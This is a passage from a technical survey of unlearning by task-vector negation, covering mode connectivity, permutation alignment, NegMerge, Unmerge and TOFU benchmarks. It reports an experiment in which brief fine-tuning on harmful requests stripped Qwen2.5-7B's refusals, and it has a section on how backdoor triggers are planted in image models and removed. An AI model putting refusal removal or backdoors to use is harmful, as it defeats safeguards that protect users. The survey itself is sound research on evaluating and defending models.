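where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Qwen2.5-7B's refusals, Chen and colleagues established p = 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The formula then allows the score to fall to 0.5 once the weights have moved by a total of about 0.004. Yet the random noise itself, spread over some seven billion weights, has a length of about 250. The theorem therefore says very little about task vectors, which were up to 3.2 long even in the much smaller CLIP models.

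Fine-tuning directions fall between these extremes, and the effect of one resembles what negation is meant to do. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B for ten steps on harmful requests with compliant answers. Moving the weights along that direction quickly destroyed the model's refusals but left mathematics, coding and general knowledge intact. They attribute the collapse to the model learning to open its replies with "Sure, here is". Such a shallow change looks more like suppression than erasure, but confirming this would require a relearning test. The edit also adds a fine-tuning update instead of subtracting one, so it bears on subtraction only by analogy.

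The flat floor of these basins comes partly from the scoring. Each benchmark answer counts as right or wrong, and when Chen and colleagues used the probability of the correct answer instead, the landscape was smooth. They argue that right-or-wrong scoring isn't the whole explanation, because the wording of the model's answers often changes inside the basin while the final answer stays correct. Still, a benchmark score can collapse suddenly when a circuit has weakened gradually to the point where a competing answer becomes more likely.

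### One basin, different abilities

A loss basin is defined for particular data. Suppose one text in a thousand requires a certain skill, and an edit raises the loss on those texts from 2 to 6. The average loss rises by only 0.004, so the edited model stays in the basin for general text even though it has lost the skill. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) reports a similar result for an unlearning method other than subtraction, where models in the same basin differed greatly in how much private information they leaked.

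Staying in the basin also doesn't show whether the skill was erased. For example, we can add a large separate part that handles every other task to the network with two weights, u and a, from the previous section. Subtracting a task vector that changes only u and a then leaves the control loss exactly constant along the whole line. Both edited models are therefore in the same basin as the original, but subtracting 1.98τ only suppressed the capability when fine-tuning had moved a alone, and erased it when fine-tuning had moved both weights.

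### Reordering the hidden units

Barriers are hard to interpret because many different sets of weights compute the same function. A layer with weights W and biases b turns its input z into σ(Wz + b), where σ acts on each hidden unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which puts the units in a new order. *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching* (2024) gives the identity behind permutation symmetry:

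σ(Wz + b) = Pᵀσ(PWz + Pb)

Reordering a layer's units, and reordering the next layer's incoming weights to match, changes the network's weights but not the function it computes. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, a number with 1,167 digits. Nothing forces two training runs that learn the same features to put them in the same order.

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that permutation symmetry accounts for the barriers between independently trained networks. They proposed that any two networks found by ordinary training are linearly mode connected once the units of one are suitably reordered. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves something weaker for a family of networks without nonlinearities. After a suitable permutation, any two zero-loss solutions are connected by a path of zero-loss solutions, though the path may be curved.

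Git Re-Basin, a 2022 method by Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, looks for the right order. Finding the best permutation exactly is computationally intractable, so the version that Lubana and colleagues use works greedily:

1. Run the same inputs through both networks and record the activations in the first hidden layer.
2. Pair each unit in one network with a unit in the other so that the activations match as closely as possible overall.
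3. Reorder the second network's units accordingly, and reorder the next layer's incoming weights to compensate.
4. Repeat for the next layer.

According to *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023), Git Re-Basin linearly connected two independently trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The conjecture has weaker support beyond pairs of networks. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the existing evidence allows a different permutation for each pair, while ideally a single order for each network would align it with all the others. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* applied the Git Re-Basin methods to its language models and found their units already aligned. The basins of those models therefore seem to be separate for some other reason, although an undiscovered permutation could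 still connect them.

### The same function at a distance of 3.46

A small example shows how misleading an unaligned comparison can be. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, and consider

f(x) = relu(x₁) − relu(x₂)

Network A has two hidden units. Network B is the same network with those units swapped. Their midpoint averages each weight in A with the corresponding weight in B.

| | First hidden unit, h₁ | Second hidden unit, h₂ | Output |
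|---|---|---|---|
| A | relu(x₁) | relu(x₂) | h₁ − h₂ |
| B | relu(x₂) | relu(x₁) | −h₁ + h₂ |
| Midpoint | relu(½x₁ + ½x₂) | relu(½x₁ + ½x₂) | 0·h₁ + 0·h₂ |

A and B give identical outputs for every input. Their four incoming weights each differ by 1 and their two outgoing weights each differ by 2, so the distance between them is √(4·1² + 2·2²) = √12, or about 3.46. The network midway between them outputs zero for every input. For the input (3, 1), the correct output is 2, so the squared error rises from 0 at A and B to 4 at the midpoint.

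Setting every weight of A to zero destroys its function completely, yet the resulting network is only 2 units from A. B is farther from A, even though it has lost nothing. Swapping B's units back reduces both its distance from A and the barrier between them to zero. A large distance and a barrier measured before aligning the units therefore do not prove erasure.

Permutation symmetry complicates comparing an edited model with a retrained reference, which usually starts from different random weights, so its units may be in a different order. Ordinary negation avoids this problem because a model and its edited copy have their units in the same order. Even with the units aligned, distance is a crude measure. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), on how well unlearned language models resist relearning, notes that distance captures the size of an update but not which weights changed. The paper argues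 that a robust edit should concentrate on weights that matter for the forget set and avoid those that matter for the retain set.

### Subtracting one model's task vector from another

Alignment matters most when the task vector comes from a different model. Suppose fine-tuning doubles network A's output weights from (1, −1) to (2, −2) and leaves the hidden units unchanged. The task vector is then (1, −1) for the output weights and zero elsewhere. Subtracting it from the original A sets the output weights to zero, so the output is zero.

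Subtracting the same vector from B changes B's output weights from (−1, 1) to (−2, 2), which doubles the function the edit was supposed to remove. Swapping the task vector's entries first gives (−1, 1), and subtracting that from B brings the output to zero.

Real networks rarely match this neatly. *Transferring Learning Trajectories of Neural Networks* (2023) permuted the weight changes from one pre-trained model and applied them to another. After further fine-tuning, the resulting model was in nearly the same basin as one fine-tuned directly, but mild barriers still separated it from the permuted source model. If the architectures differ, their units may have no one-to-one matching. Park and Cho (2026), in *Platonic Task Arithmetic*, therefore transfer a task's effect on the outputs instead of its weight changes. They record how fine-tuning changes the similarity between a set of images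 and the captions for each class, then look for an edit that produces the same change, or its reverse, in another model. The recorded changes had an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between different models fine-tuned on the same task and 0.23 between different tasks on the same model.

Park and Cho's main method for negation multiplies the last layer of the image encoder by a matrix. Every earlier layer keeps its original weights, so it still computes whatever it computed about the task before the edit.

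### What "mechanism" means in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*

Lubana and colleagues use barriers to study how a network makes its predictions. A network can recognise an aeroplane from its shape or from the blue sky behind it, and both approaches may score equally well on ordinary photographs. They suppose that independent hidden factors, such as shape and background, generate each image. An intervention changes one factor and leaves the others alone. A network is invariant to an intervention if its loss doesn't rise. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions:

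I(θ₁) = I(θ₂)

where I(θ) is the set of interventions to which the network with weights θ is invariant.

This definition is about behaviour, so it doesn't require the two networks to have the same circuits, and the result depends on which interventions the experimenter considers. It also can't distinguish erasure from suppression. If a network no longer responds to traffic signs, changing the sign in a picture won't raise its loss, whether the sign detector is gone or just disconnected from the output.

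Lubana and colleagues planted spurious cues in image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the cue is a small box whose position identifies the class. In CIFAR-100, the box's colour and position together identify the class. In a third dataset, Dominoes, the cue is a picture of clothing paired with each CIFAR-10 image. Networks trained on these datasets tend to rely on the cues rather than the photographs because the cues are easier to learn. Lubana and colleagues tested the networks on images with the cue kept, removed or randomised, and on images with the photograph swapped but the cue left in place.

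A network trained with the box cue and one trained without it rely on different features. Lubana and colleagues could connect the two with a curved low-loss path but not a straight one, even after permuting the units. The curved path is expected, because they prove that a continuous low-loss path always exists between two such networks with enough spare units, however different their mechanisms are.

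They then fine-tuned the cue-trained networks on images without cues. With small or medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually remained linearly connected to the original on images with cues, and it still relied on the box. With a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one stopped relying on the box. When the cue had predicted the label perfectly during the original training, a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate, because the network had learned nothing useful about the photographs. None of these experiments subtracted a task vector, but by analogy they suggest that gentle fine-tuning may produce a τ that hardly alters the mechanism behind an existing behaviour.

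### How connectivity-based fine-tuning works

Lubana and colleagues turned this pattern into a method called connectivity-based fine-tuning, or CBFT. It starts from the cue-trained weights θ_C and uses a small set of images without cues, 2,500 in their tests. It also needs data with the cue. Training minimises the sum of three terms:

- The classification loss on the clean images.
- A barrier loss, |1 − L(θ_t)|, where θ_t is a randomly chosen point on the line between the current weights and θ_C, and L is the loss on images with the cue. Minimising it pushes the loss on the line towards 1, which creates a barrier. Without a target value, training could increase that loss indefinitely.
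- An invariance loss, which brings each class's average activations in the second-to-last layer closer together for images with and without the cue.

The table gives accuracy (%) on CIFAR-10 when 80% of the original training images had the box. A network that ignores the box should score the same in the first three columns and about 10% (chance) in the last.

| | No cue | Correct cue | Random cue | Random photograph, cue kept |
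|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 71.3 | 97.7 | 37.6 | 63.6 |
| CBFT | 70.0 | 70.0 | 69.5 | 9.7 |
| CBFT without the barrier loss | 71.6 | 89.9 | 66.3 | 23.5 |
| CBFT without the invariance loss | 69.3 | 64.8 | 68.1 | 9.7 |
| Training from scratch on the clean images | 47.5 | 47.4 | 47.5 | 9.7 |

CBFT stopped the network from using the box as a cue and preserved much more of its other ability than training from scratch could provide. Lubana and colleagues describe the resulting representations as completely invariant to the cue, but this description fits CIFAR-10 better than CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-100, with 80% of the training images carrying the cue, the CBFT network scored 34.6% without the cue and 69.3% with it. It also classified 27.9% of images correctly from the box alone, when chance is 1%. These scores don't measure how much training it would take to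 restore a network's use of the cue.

Creating a barrier did not by itself teach the network to ignore the cue. Without the invariance loss, accuracy on Dominoes at the same cue rate was 71.3% with the clothing picture absent and 20.1% with the correct one present. Lubana and colleagues think such networks can come to use the cue in reverse. But accuracy was almost the same with a random clothing picture, at 22.2%, so the pictures may instead have been distracting the network.

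The barrier loss also uses the straight line between the two sets of weights without first aligning their hidden units. In principle, a network could satisfy it by swapping its hidden units, as B does, without changing what it computes. Gradient descent starting at θ_C is unlikely to find such a solution, but satisfying the barrier loss still doesn't guarantee a new mechanism.

### Whether connected networks share a mechanism

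The central conjecture of *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* is that two networks are mechanistically dissimilar if they cannot be linearly connected, even after allowing for permutations and other symmetries of the architecture. Lubana and colleagues tested it with the greedy matching procedure from Git Re-Basin. This procedure can miss a suitable permutation, so any barrier that remains in their experiments is evidence of a real difference but not proof.

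Later papers often claim more than this. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023) says Lubana and colleagues prove the conjecture. Cheng and Amiri credit them with the converse, that linearly connected networks share internal mechanisms, and use it to judge whether unlearning methods resemble retraining.

Lubana and colleagues allow for exceptions to the converse, and give a system of linear equations as an example. In a simple case, x₁ and x₂ are equal in every training example, and the correct output is their common value. One model uses only x₁, with weights (1, 0), and another uses only x₂, with weights (0, 1). Every mixture (1 − t, t) also gives the right answer, so there is no barrier between the models. But randomising x₁ breaks the first model and leaves the second unaffected, so their mechanisms differ.

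The theorem in the paper's appendix supports the converse of the conjecture, that different mechanisms imply a barrier, but only in a restricted setting. It covers networks with one hidden layer and measures a feature's complexity by the number of linear pieces needed to read the label from it. If two such networks rely on features of different complexity, no permutation makes them linearly connected. The theorem doesn't apply to mechanisms of equal complexity. Lubana and colleagues consider that exception unlikely in practice, because ordinary training should make a network learn all the equally simple features that predict the label.

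Even if the converse held generally, it would only concern which input features two networks use, and the networks could still differ in how much training they need to relearn a capability. *LLM Unlearning Reveals a Stronger-Than-Expected Coreset Effect in Current Benchmarks* (2025) found strong linear connectivity between a language model unlearned on a full forget set and one unlearned on a small part of it, yet suggests that the second model may be less robust to later fine-tuning.

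## Forgetting benchmarks and evidence from model merging

Most evidence about negation consists of scores on target and control tasks. Ilharco and colleagues set this pattern in 2022 with two experiments.

In the first, they subtracted the vectors for the eight image tasks from CLIP models, one at a time, with ImageNet as the control. The second aimed to make GPT-2 Large, an early language model, write less toxic text. They fine-tuned it on online comments rated highly toxic, subtracted the resulting vector from the original model, and ran a toxicity classifier on a thousand texts from the edited model. The control was perplexity on Wikipedia articles, where a lower score means the model predicts ordinary text better.

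| | CLIP (largest): target tasks, % | CLIP: ImageNet, % | GPT-2: toxic texts, % | GPT-2: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 64.8 | 75.5 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0 | 72.9 | 0.8 | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9 | 72.9 | 4.8 | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9 | 16.3 | 0.0 | over 10¹⁰ |
| Fine-tuned on the target | 94.0 | 72.6 | 57 | 16.6 |

For CLIP, the random vector matches the task vector's length in every layer. Both lowered ImageNet accuracy by 2.6 points, but the task vector lowered target accuracy by 45.8 points and the random vector by only 3.9. General damage therefore can't explain the forgetting, which depends on the direction of the edit. The comparison doesn't show what the edit changes inside the model, because an edit that only disconnected a circuit from the output would also lower target accuracy more than a random one.

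The gradient ascent row shows why the control matters. GPT-2 stopped producing toxic text because it stopped producing anything like English.

Subtraction did not completely remove the capability in either experiment. The 19.0% score on the eight image tasks is a large drop, but it is well above the 5% or so expected from guessing. The GPT-2 figure measures how often the model writes toxic text, not whether it can. The unedited model did so 4.8% of the time, but fine-tuning raised that to 57% with almost no change in perplexity. The 0.8% rate after subtraction could likewise understate the model's remaining ability.

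### How far an edit stays selective

Park and Cho ran a much larger test on six families of image-and-text models. They mainly used their last-layer edit, which reverses a task's effect on the outputs instead of subtracting a task vector. For each of eight tasks, they applied edits derived from each of the six models to the other five, for a total of 240 combinations.

At λ = 0.5, average accuracy on the removed task fell by 23.0 points, while accuracy fell by 1.0 point on CIFAR-100 and 1.7 on ImageNet. At λ = 1, the removed task had lost 35.2 points, falling from 61.0% to 25.8%, while CIFAR-100 had lost 4.5 and ImageNet 6.7. The first half of the edit thus removed 23 points of target accuracy for each point lost on CIFAR-100, and the second half only about 3.5. Beyond λ = 1, Park and Cho found that all three scores fell in parallel, so the edit was no longer selective and made the model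 worse overall. Close to complete forgetting, the last eight-point drop on the target came with a 25-point drop on the control.

This may be because the target and control tasks share features. A small edit would mostly affect whatever is specific to the target task, while a larger one could lower accuracy further only by damaging the shared features.

Park and Cho also tried ordinary negation within a single model. At λ = 1, this lowered accuracy by 30.1 points on the target task, 13.4 on CIFAR-100 and less than 2 on ImageNet. Anyone who checked only ImageNet, as Ilharco and colleagues did in their main comparison, would have concluded that the edit did little damage beyond the target task. Park and Cho fixed λ in advance for every edit. A value tuned to protect CIFAR-100 would do less damage there but presumably also cause less forgetting of the target task.

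### Tests on language models

Recent language-model experiments often use TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Since the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from fine-tuning. Researchers can therefore produce a retrained reference with little compute, by fine-tuning the original model only on the authors it is allowed to remember.

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2 models with one and three billion parameters on all the authors. They then fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the unwanted authors alone, and subtracted that copy's task vector from the first model:

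θ(new) = θ(all authors) − [θ(unwanted authors only) − θ(original)]

The table gives extraction strength, averaged over experiments that removed 1%, 5% and 10% of the data. A value of 0.7 means that the model must be given the first 30% of an answer to complete the rest word for word.

| | 1B: unwanted authors | 1B: other authors | 3B: unwanted authors | 3B: other authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 0.726 | 0.737 | 0.899 | 0.884 |
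| Task vector subtracted | 0.059 | 0.207 | 0.058 | 0.304 |
| Rescaled task vector subtracted | 0.072 | 0.376 | 0.082 | 0.563 |
| Retrained reference | 0.064 | 0.748 | 0.066 | 0.887 |

Plain subtraction lowered the model's performance on the unwanted authors to the level of the reference, but performance on most of the other invented authors fell too. Knowledge of real authors and world facts held up well. The task vector for a few invented authors probably contains much that helps with all of them, such as the style of the questions and answers. Cai and colleagues looked at the 30 weights that the subtraction changed most in one experiment and found that most had moved in a direction that raises the loss on the other authors.

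Their remedy multiplies each entry of the task vector by

|g(forget)| / (|g(forget)| + |g(retain)|)

where the two g's are the gradients of the loss on the forget set and the retain set for that weight. If the first gradient is three times as large as the second, the edit uses three quarters of the entry. This rescaling roughly doubled extraction strength for the other authors, which still left it well short of the reference.

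Models with similar extraction strength can still differ on forget quality, another measure in the same experiments. Forget quality compares how strongly a model and the reference prefer right answers about the unwanted authors to wrong ones. It is the logarithm of a p-value, so 0 means that a statistical test finds no difference. The smaller model scored −11.8 before the edit and −6.2 after plain subtraction, although its extraction strength after subtraction was almost the same as the reference's (0.059 and 0.064). The remaining difference could be a trace of knowledge, or it could be over-forgetting, in which the edit makes the right answers less likely than they would be for a model that had never learned them. With the rescaled vector, the score was −0.7.

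Damage also builds up over repeated edits. In *Adaptive Localization of Knowledge Negation for Continual LLM Unlearning*, Wuerkaixi, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtracted five task vectors, each for four TOFU authors, one after another from Phi-1.5, a small language model. A combined score for everything the model should have kept fell from 0.52 to 0.48, 0.46, 0.39, 0.33 and 0.30.

This happens partly because the requests resemble one another. Using a different unlearning method, Wuerkaixi and colleagues showed that removing the first authors also weakens the model's knowledge of later ones. Fine-tuning on a later author then starts from a lower probability of the right answer, so it makes larger changes, and subtracting them removes too much. Their version of negation sets easier training targets for partly forgotten data and steers each request towards different weights. After five requests,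 it kept the combined score at 0.45 with a similar amount of forgetting.

### Why overlap hurts both addition and subtraction

Researchers who merge models encountered this problem first. Kuo, Setlur and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Unlearning of Finetuning Data via Model Merging at Scale*, fine-tuned a separate copy of a language model on each of the 200 TOFU authors and merged the copies. The merged model answered questions no better than the original model. In the merged model, 587 million weights had moved in the opposite direction from those in a copy fine-tuned on one author.

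Suppose fine-tuning on task A raises a single weight by 0.03 and fine-tuning on task B lowers it by 0.02. Adding both vectors raises the weight by 0.01, which is a third of the change for A and in the wrong direction for B. If B instead raises the weight by 0.02, the two changes no longer conflict when added, but subtracting A's vector lowers the weight by 0.03, which harms B as well as A.

When two tasks depend on the same weight, adding their task vectors therefore causes interference if the changes conflict, and subtracting one causes interference if they match. If B is a control task the model already does well, the sign hardly matters, because a large enough change in either direction raises B's loss. Both operations avoid interference only where the tasks use separate parts of the network, or at least separate directions in its weights.

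### Sign agreement in NegMerge

Merging methods often look at the signs of task-vector entries to decide which ones to combine. Kim, Han and Choe (2025), in *NegMerge*, apply the idea to forgetting. Their starting point is that the outcome of negation depends heavily on the fine-tuning settings, such as the learning rate. For the small CLIP model, accuracy on the forget set varied by up to 15 percentage points from one choice to another. Instead of picking the best vector and discarding the rest, they use all of them:

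1. Fine-tune the model on the forget set 10 to 30 times with different settings, and compute a task vector each time.
2. Keep only the entries that have the same sign in every vector, and set the others to zero.
3. Average the vectors and subtract the result, scaled as usual.

The reasoning is that all runs share the forget set, so changes common to all of them should come from the data, and the rest from the settings. On the smallest CLIP model, NegMerge reduced accuracy on the target tasks to 20.8%, compared with 23.6% for the best single vector, with ImageNet accuracy at about 60% in both cases. On the largest model, target accuracy was 17.3% with NegMerge and 19.2% with the best single vector.

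Subtracting the agreeing and conflicting entries separately gives better evidence about separability than these modest gains do. The unedited model scored 59.6% on photographs of cars. Accuracy fell to 27.4% when Kim and colleagues subtracted only the agreeing entries, 31.7% when they subtracted all of them, and 40.2% when they subtracted only the conflicting ones. The agreeing entries carry more of the task, but subtracting the conflicting ones still lowered accuracy by 19 points, so sign agreement only roughly identifies which entries matter for it.

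With 30 vectors for the car task, about 10% of the entries passed the test. If signs were coin flips, about two in a billion would pass. Runs that start from the same weights and use the same data would agree to some extent anyway, but the result suggests that the effect of the forget set is concentrated enough to find.

NegMerge gets its lower scores while leaving about 90% of the weights unchanged. But it can't isolate one capability from another if the network doesn't keep them separate. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, the unedited model scored 63.3% and the NegMerge model still scored 47.2%, possibly because scenes share more with ImageNet's ordinary photographs than cars do.

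### How Unmerge works

*UNMERGE* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) treats forgetting as merging in reverse. Plain negation does nothing to keep the subtracted vector away from features that other data need. *UNMERGE* starts with a model trained on all the data and takes τ, the difference between its weights and the starting weights. It then tries to find the part of τ that belongs to the forget set and subtracts only that part.

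1. They run the forget set and the retain set through the network once and record the inputs that reach each layer.
2. For each layer, they pick a small number of directions that describe the forget inputs. These span the forget subspace. Directions for the retain inputs span the retain subspace. One version takes the directions in which the inputs are largest. Another takes those that best distinguish the forget set from the retain set.
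3. For each layer, they choose a forget component τ(F) that makes the following sum small:

   ‖(τ − τ(F))·P(F)‖² + β‖τ(F)·P(R)‖² + γ‖τ(F)‖²

P(F) and P(R) project onto the forget and retain subspaces, and β and γ are positive constants. The method then subtracts λτ(F) from the layer's weights.

Step 2 works because each gradient step adds a product of an error signal and the layer's input to the layer's weights. The total weight change therefore acts almost entirely along directions that the inputs took during training, so a few input directions can describe most of it.

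The first term in the sum is small when the part of τ that remains has little effect on forget inputs. The second is small when the correction has little effect on retain inputs, and the third limits the size of the correction. The exact minimum has a simple form. For a forget direction whose overlap with the retain subspace is σ, from 0 for none to 1 for complete, the correction removes this share of τ:

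1 / (1 + γ + βσ²)

With β = 4 and γ = 0, for example, the edit removes all of τ along a direction that only the forget set uses, half of it where σ is 0.5, and a fifth along a fully shared direction. Tang and colleagues stop the optimiser after 100 steps, so in practice the largest components don't quite reach these values.

The formula thus quantifies the earlier concern about shared features. When Tang and colleagues removed each term in turn, the second term accounted for nearly all of the method's advantage over simply projecting onto the forget subspace.

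### Overlap falls with depth

Tang and colleagues measured σ in ResNet-50 image classifiers, with the five tree classes of CIFAR-100 as the forget set. With 16 directions per subspace, the average overlap was 0.8 to 1.0 in the early blocks of layers and 0.4 to 0.6 in the last block. Early layers detect edges and textures, which trees share with other objects, while late layers represent particular kinds of object.

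The overlap is high even in the late layers. The last block's layers have at least 512 inputs, and in 512 dimensions a random direction would have an overlap of only about 0.18 with a random 16-dimensional subspace. Trees and the other classes are therefore easier to separate late in the network but still far from independent.

In line with this, forgetting worked better when Tang and colleagues left the early layers unchanged. Skipping at least the first 35 convolutional layers preserved the drop in accuracy on the forget set and improved accuracy on other images by 2 to 5 points. This is useful for class removal, but it also means that the early layers used to recognise trees keep their original weights.

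The next table compares the methods on models that started from pre-trained weights. The CIFAR-100 figures are averages over three groups of five classes, and the TinyImageNet figures are for ten classes of dogs and cats. The last column is the product of three numbers, each equal to 1 minus the gap to the retrained model on one of the accuracies, so a perfect match scores 1. The Unmerge rows show the best version for each dataset.

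| | Forgotten classes, % | Retained training images, % | Test images, % | Match with retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-100** | | | | |
| Retrained reference | 0.0 | 100.0 | 80.5 | 1 |
| Plain negation | 2.3 | 95.1 | 72.8 | 0.858 |
| NegMerge | 3.4 | 95.8 | 73.5 | 0.860 |
| Unmerge | 0.1 | 99.8 | 79.3 | 0.985 |
| **TinyImageNet** | | | | |
| Retrained reference | 0.0 | 100.0 | 74.5 | 1 |
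| Plain negation | 0.3 | 89.7 | 62.6 | 0.789 |
| NegMerge | 0.9 | 91.6 | 64.3 | 0.816 |
| Unmerge | 0.0 | 99.9 | 73.6 | 0.990 |

All three methods nearly eliminate correct answers on the forgotten classes. They differ mainly in their effect on the other classes, where plain negation loses 8 to 12 points of accuracy on test images. Tang and colleagues attribute this loss to overlap between the vector it subtracts and the retain directions. When they trained the TinyImageNet model from scratch, plain negation also left more accuracy on the dogs and cats it was meant to remove, 8.5% compared with 0.5% for Unmerge.

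Unmerge also did reasonably well in a short trial on a language model. On TOFU, with a three-billion-parameter Llama model, it reached a utility of 0.630, compared with 0.650 for the retrained reference. There was no statistically significant difference between the two models' answers about the authors to be forgotten (p = 0.13).

### When the forget set has no subspace of its own

Because Unmerge measures overlap before it changes anything, it can give some warning that a request will fail. Tang and colleagues turn the overlap into a separability score, meant to indicate whether a request contains a concept that the edit can act on. They report a score of 0.17 for their tests on parts of the tree data. Finding the cut-off would require scores for many easy and hard requests.

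In those tests, the edit was supposed to remove some images of trees rather than trees altogether. The first test's forget set was half the images in each tree class. The overall match with retraining looked good, at 0.94 to 0.97, but the breakdown by class showed that the edit had lowered accuracy equally on both halves. It had weakened the concept of each tree instead of removing only the chosen images.

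In the second test, the forget set was a random selection of images, and Unmerge did almost nothing. This follows from the formula, because the main directions of a random sample are close to those of the data it came from, so σ is near 1 everywhere and the second term keeps the correction small. None of the other methods Tang and colleagues tried reproduced the results of retraining either. Two methods that train on false labels came closer on accuracy but made the deleted images easier to identify. An attack that guesses which images were in the training data succeeded 84% to 88% of the time, compared with 63% to 68% on a retrained model.

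Kim and colleagues got better results from negation on a similar problem, removing a random 10% of CIFAR-10. Their retrained reference model still classified 94.8% of the deleted images correctly because it had learned the same classes from other images. The model edited with the best single task vector scored 94.9%, but it had also lost accuracy on images it was supposed to keep. Its accuracy was 3.5 points lower on deleted images than on retained ones, compared with a gap of 5.2 points for the reference. With NegMerge the gap was only 2.5 points, although on average it matched the retrained model more closely than the single-vector edit did.

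Triantafillou and colleagues' distinction between untraining examples and unlearning a concept explains most of this. Subtraction acts on what the examples in the forget set have in common, so it has much less to remove when they are a random sample than when they represent a concept.

### Backdoors

A model can learn some behaviours, such as backdoors, that have hardly any connection to the rest of what it does. To create a backdoor, an attacker adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to a few training images and labels them all with the same wrong class. The trained model then behaves normally unless an image contains the trigger.

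In *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition*, Abdelraheem, Favero and colleagues (2025) removed backdoors from CLIP models by negation. They fine-tuned the infected model on 2,000 images with the trigger and the attacker's label, which strengthened the backdoor, then subtracted the resulting vector from the infected model. They tried three kinds of trigger (a visible patch, faint noise over the whole image and a slight warping) on three datasets. Before the subtraction, the attacks succeeded on 91% to nearly 100% of images with the trigger. Afterwards, they succeeded on at most 2%, and the models kept 95% to 99% of their accuracy on clean images.

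This is a much better trade-off than negation achieves on ordinary image tasks, probably because clean images never contain the trigger. Abdelraheem and colleagues split the infected model's task vector into a trigger part and a remainder. They found that the two parts came close to weight disentanglement, so each mainly affected its own kind of input.

Abdelraheem and colleagues took the vector from an infected ImageNet model and subtracted it from a SUN397 model with the same kind of patch but a different target class. The attack's success rate fell from 91.2% to 1.0%. This suggests that the subtraction does more than break the link to one label and that the vector acts on something the two backdoors share, perhaps the detection of the patch. The transfer worked less well for the noise trigger, where it lowered ordinary accuracy by 12 points.

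The method needs examples of the trigger, or a good imitation. When Abdelraheem and colleagues reconstructed the trigger from the infected model, negation still worked against several attacks, though in a larger CLIP model one attack still succeeded 15% of the time. The reconstruction tool fails to detect BadCLIP, a trigger optimised against CLIP. We also can't tell from a low success rate whether a second attacker could reinstall the same backdoor more easily than they could install it in a model that never had it.

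### Exact removal from a merged model

Kuo and colleagues avoid that uncertainty by building the model so that its parts stay separable. They fine-tune a copy of the pre-trained model on each task, where a task might be one user's data, and add up the task vectors:

θ(merged) = θ₀ + τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ

Subtracting τ₂ gives exactly the same weights as building the model without the second user's data, so the relearning ratio must be 1, and no test score is needed to establish this.

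In their TOFU experiment, Cai and colleagues also subtract a vector trained on the unwanted data alone, but they subtract it from a model trained on all the authors together. Such a model isn't a sum of separate vectors, so no single term in it corresponds to the unwanted authors.

To save storage, Kuo and colleagues keep only the merged model and recompute a user's vector when a deletion request arrives. For deletion to be exact, the second training run must reproduce the first to the last digit, which requires the user's data, the same random seeds and identical hardware and software. This method needs much less retraining than a single model trained on the pooled data. If 500 users leave one after another, it retrains on about 500 users' data in total. The single model would need retraining on everyone who remained after each departure, or about 125,000 users' data in total, counting repeats.

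The bigger problem is lost accuracy, because merging hundreds of vectors causes the interference described above. Kuo and colleagues reduce this interference by drawing a random sign for every weight before training. Each user's fine-tuning may change a weight only in the direction of its sign, and a list called a mask records which weights changed. When the system answers that user, it applies only the merged vector's entries for those weights.

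With 200 TOFU authors, this raised the average probability of the right answer from 0.09 to 0.94. With common signs but no masks, it stayed at 0.09. Two vectors with no conflicting signs can still interfere if one changes a weight that must stay fixed for the other to work. Each mask depends on only one user's data, so deleting a user doesn't affect the others. Kuo and colleagues scaled the method to 2,500 tasks.

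None of this helps with an ability learned in pre-training, because pre-training mixes all its data in one run and leaves no separate vector to subtract. Even after exact deletion, a model may still be able to do the deleted task. In one of the experiments, each task was to judge the sentiment of one person's tweets. The pre-trained model could already do this fairly well, so after a deletion the system could still judge that person's tweets using what it had learned from other data.

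### Low scores from edits that erase little

A model can thus keep a good score after complete removal, and it can also fail a test of a capability it still has internally. Hiding, the baseline described earlier, deletes only the final layer's rows for the unwanted classes, but it would score almost perfectly on the comparison with retraining that Tang and colleagues report. Accuracy on those classes would be zero, as in the retrained model, and accuracy on the others would stay the same or rise slightly. This is partly why Tang and colleagues also compare the internal features of edited and retrained models.

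Weight measurements don't supply the missing evidence. In the tree experiment, two retrained models differed from each other by a relative distance of 0.72 to 0.73, while the unedited model and the Unmerge model each differed from a retrained model by 0.75. The edit removed nearly all correct answers about trees without bringing the weights any closer to those of a model that had never seen trees.

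Park and Cho tested ordinary negation, which changes weights throughout the image encoder, and their own last-layer edit on the same models and tasks. Accuracy on the removed task was 28.2% after ordinary negation and 22.1% after the last-layer edit. By the usual standard, the last-layer edit causes more forgetting, and it also does less harm to performance on CIFAR-100. But it changes only the last layer, so putting the original layer back restores the original model.

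## What remains inside the network after the score has dropped

Park and Cho's edit is an easy case because it changes only the last layer. Ordinary subtraction changes weights throughout the network, so researchers have to look at the activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, to find out what it leaves behind.

### Four ways to look inside

A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on one layer's activations while the network's own weights stay fixed. For activations h, it learns weights w and a constant b so that

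σ(w·h + b)

is close to 1 when, say, a picture contains a tree and close to 0 when it doesn't. Here σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe works on new pictures, the layer carries enough information to tell trees from other things. That doesn't mean the network uses the information.

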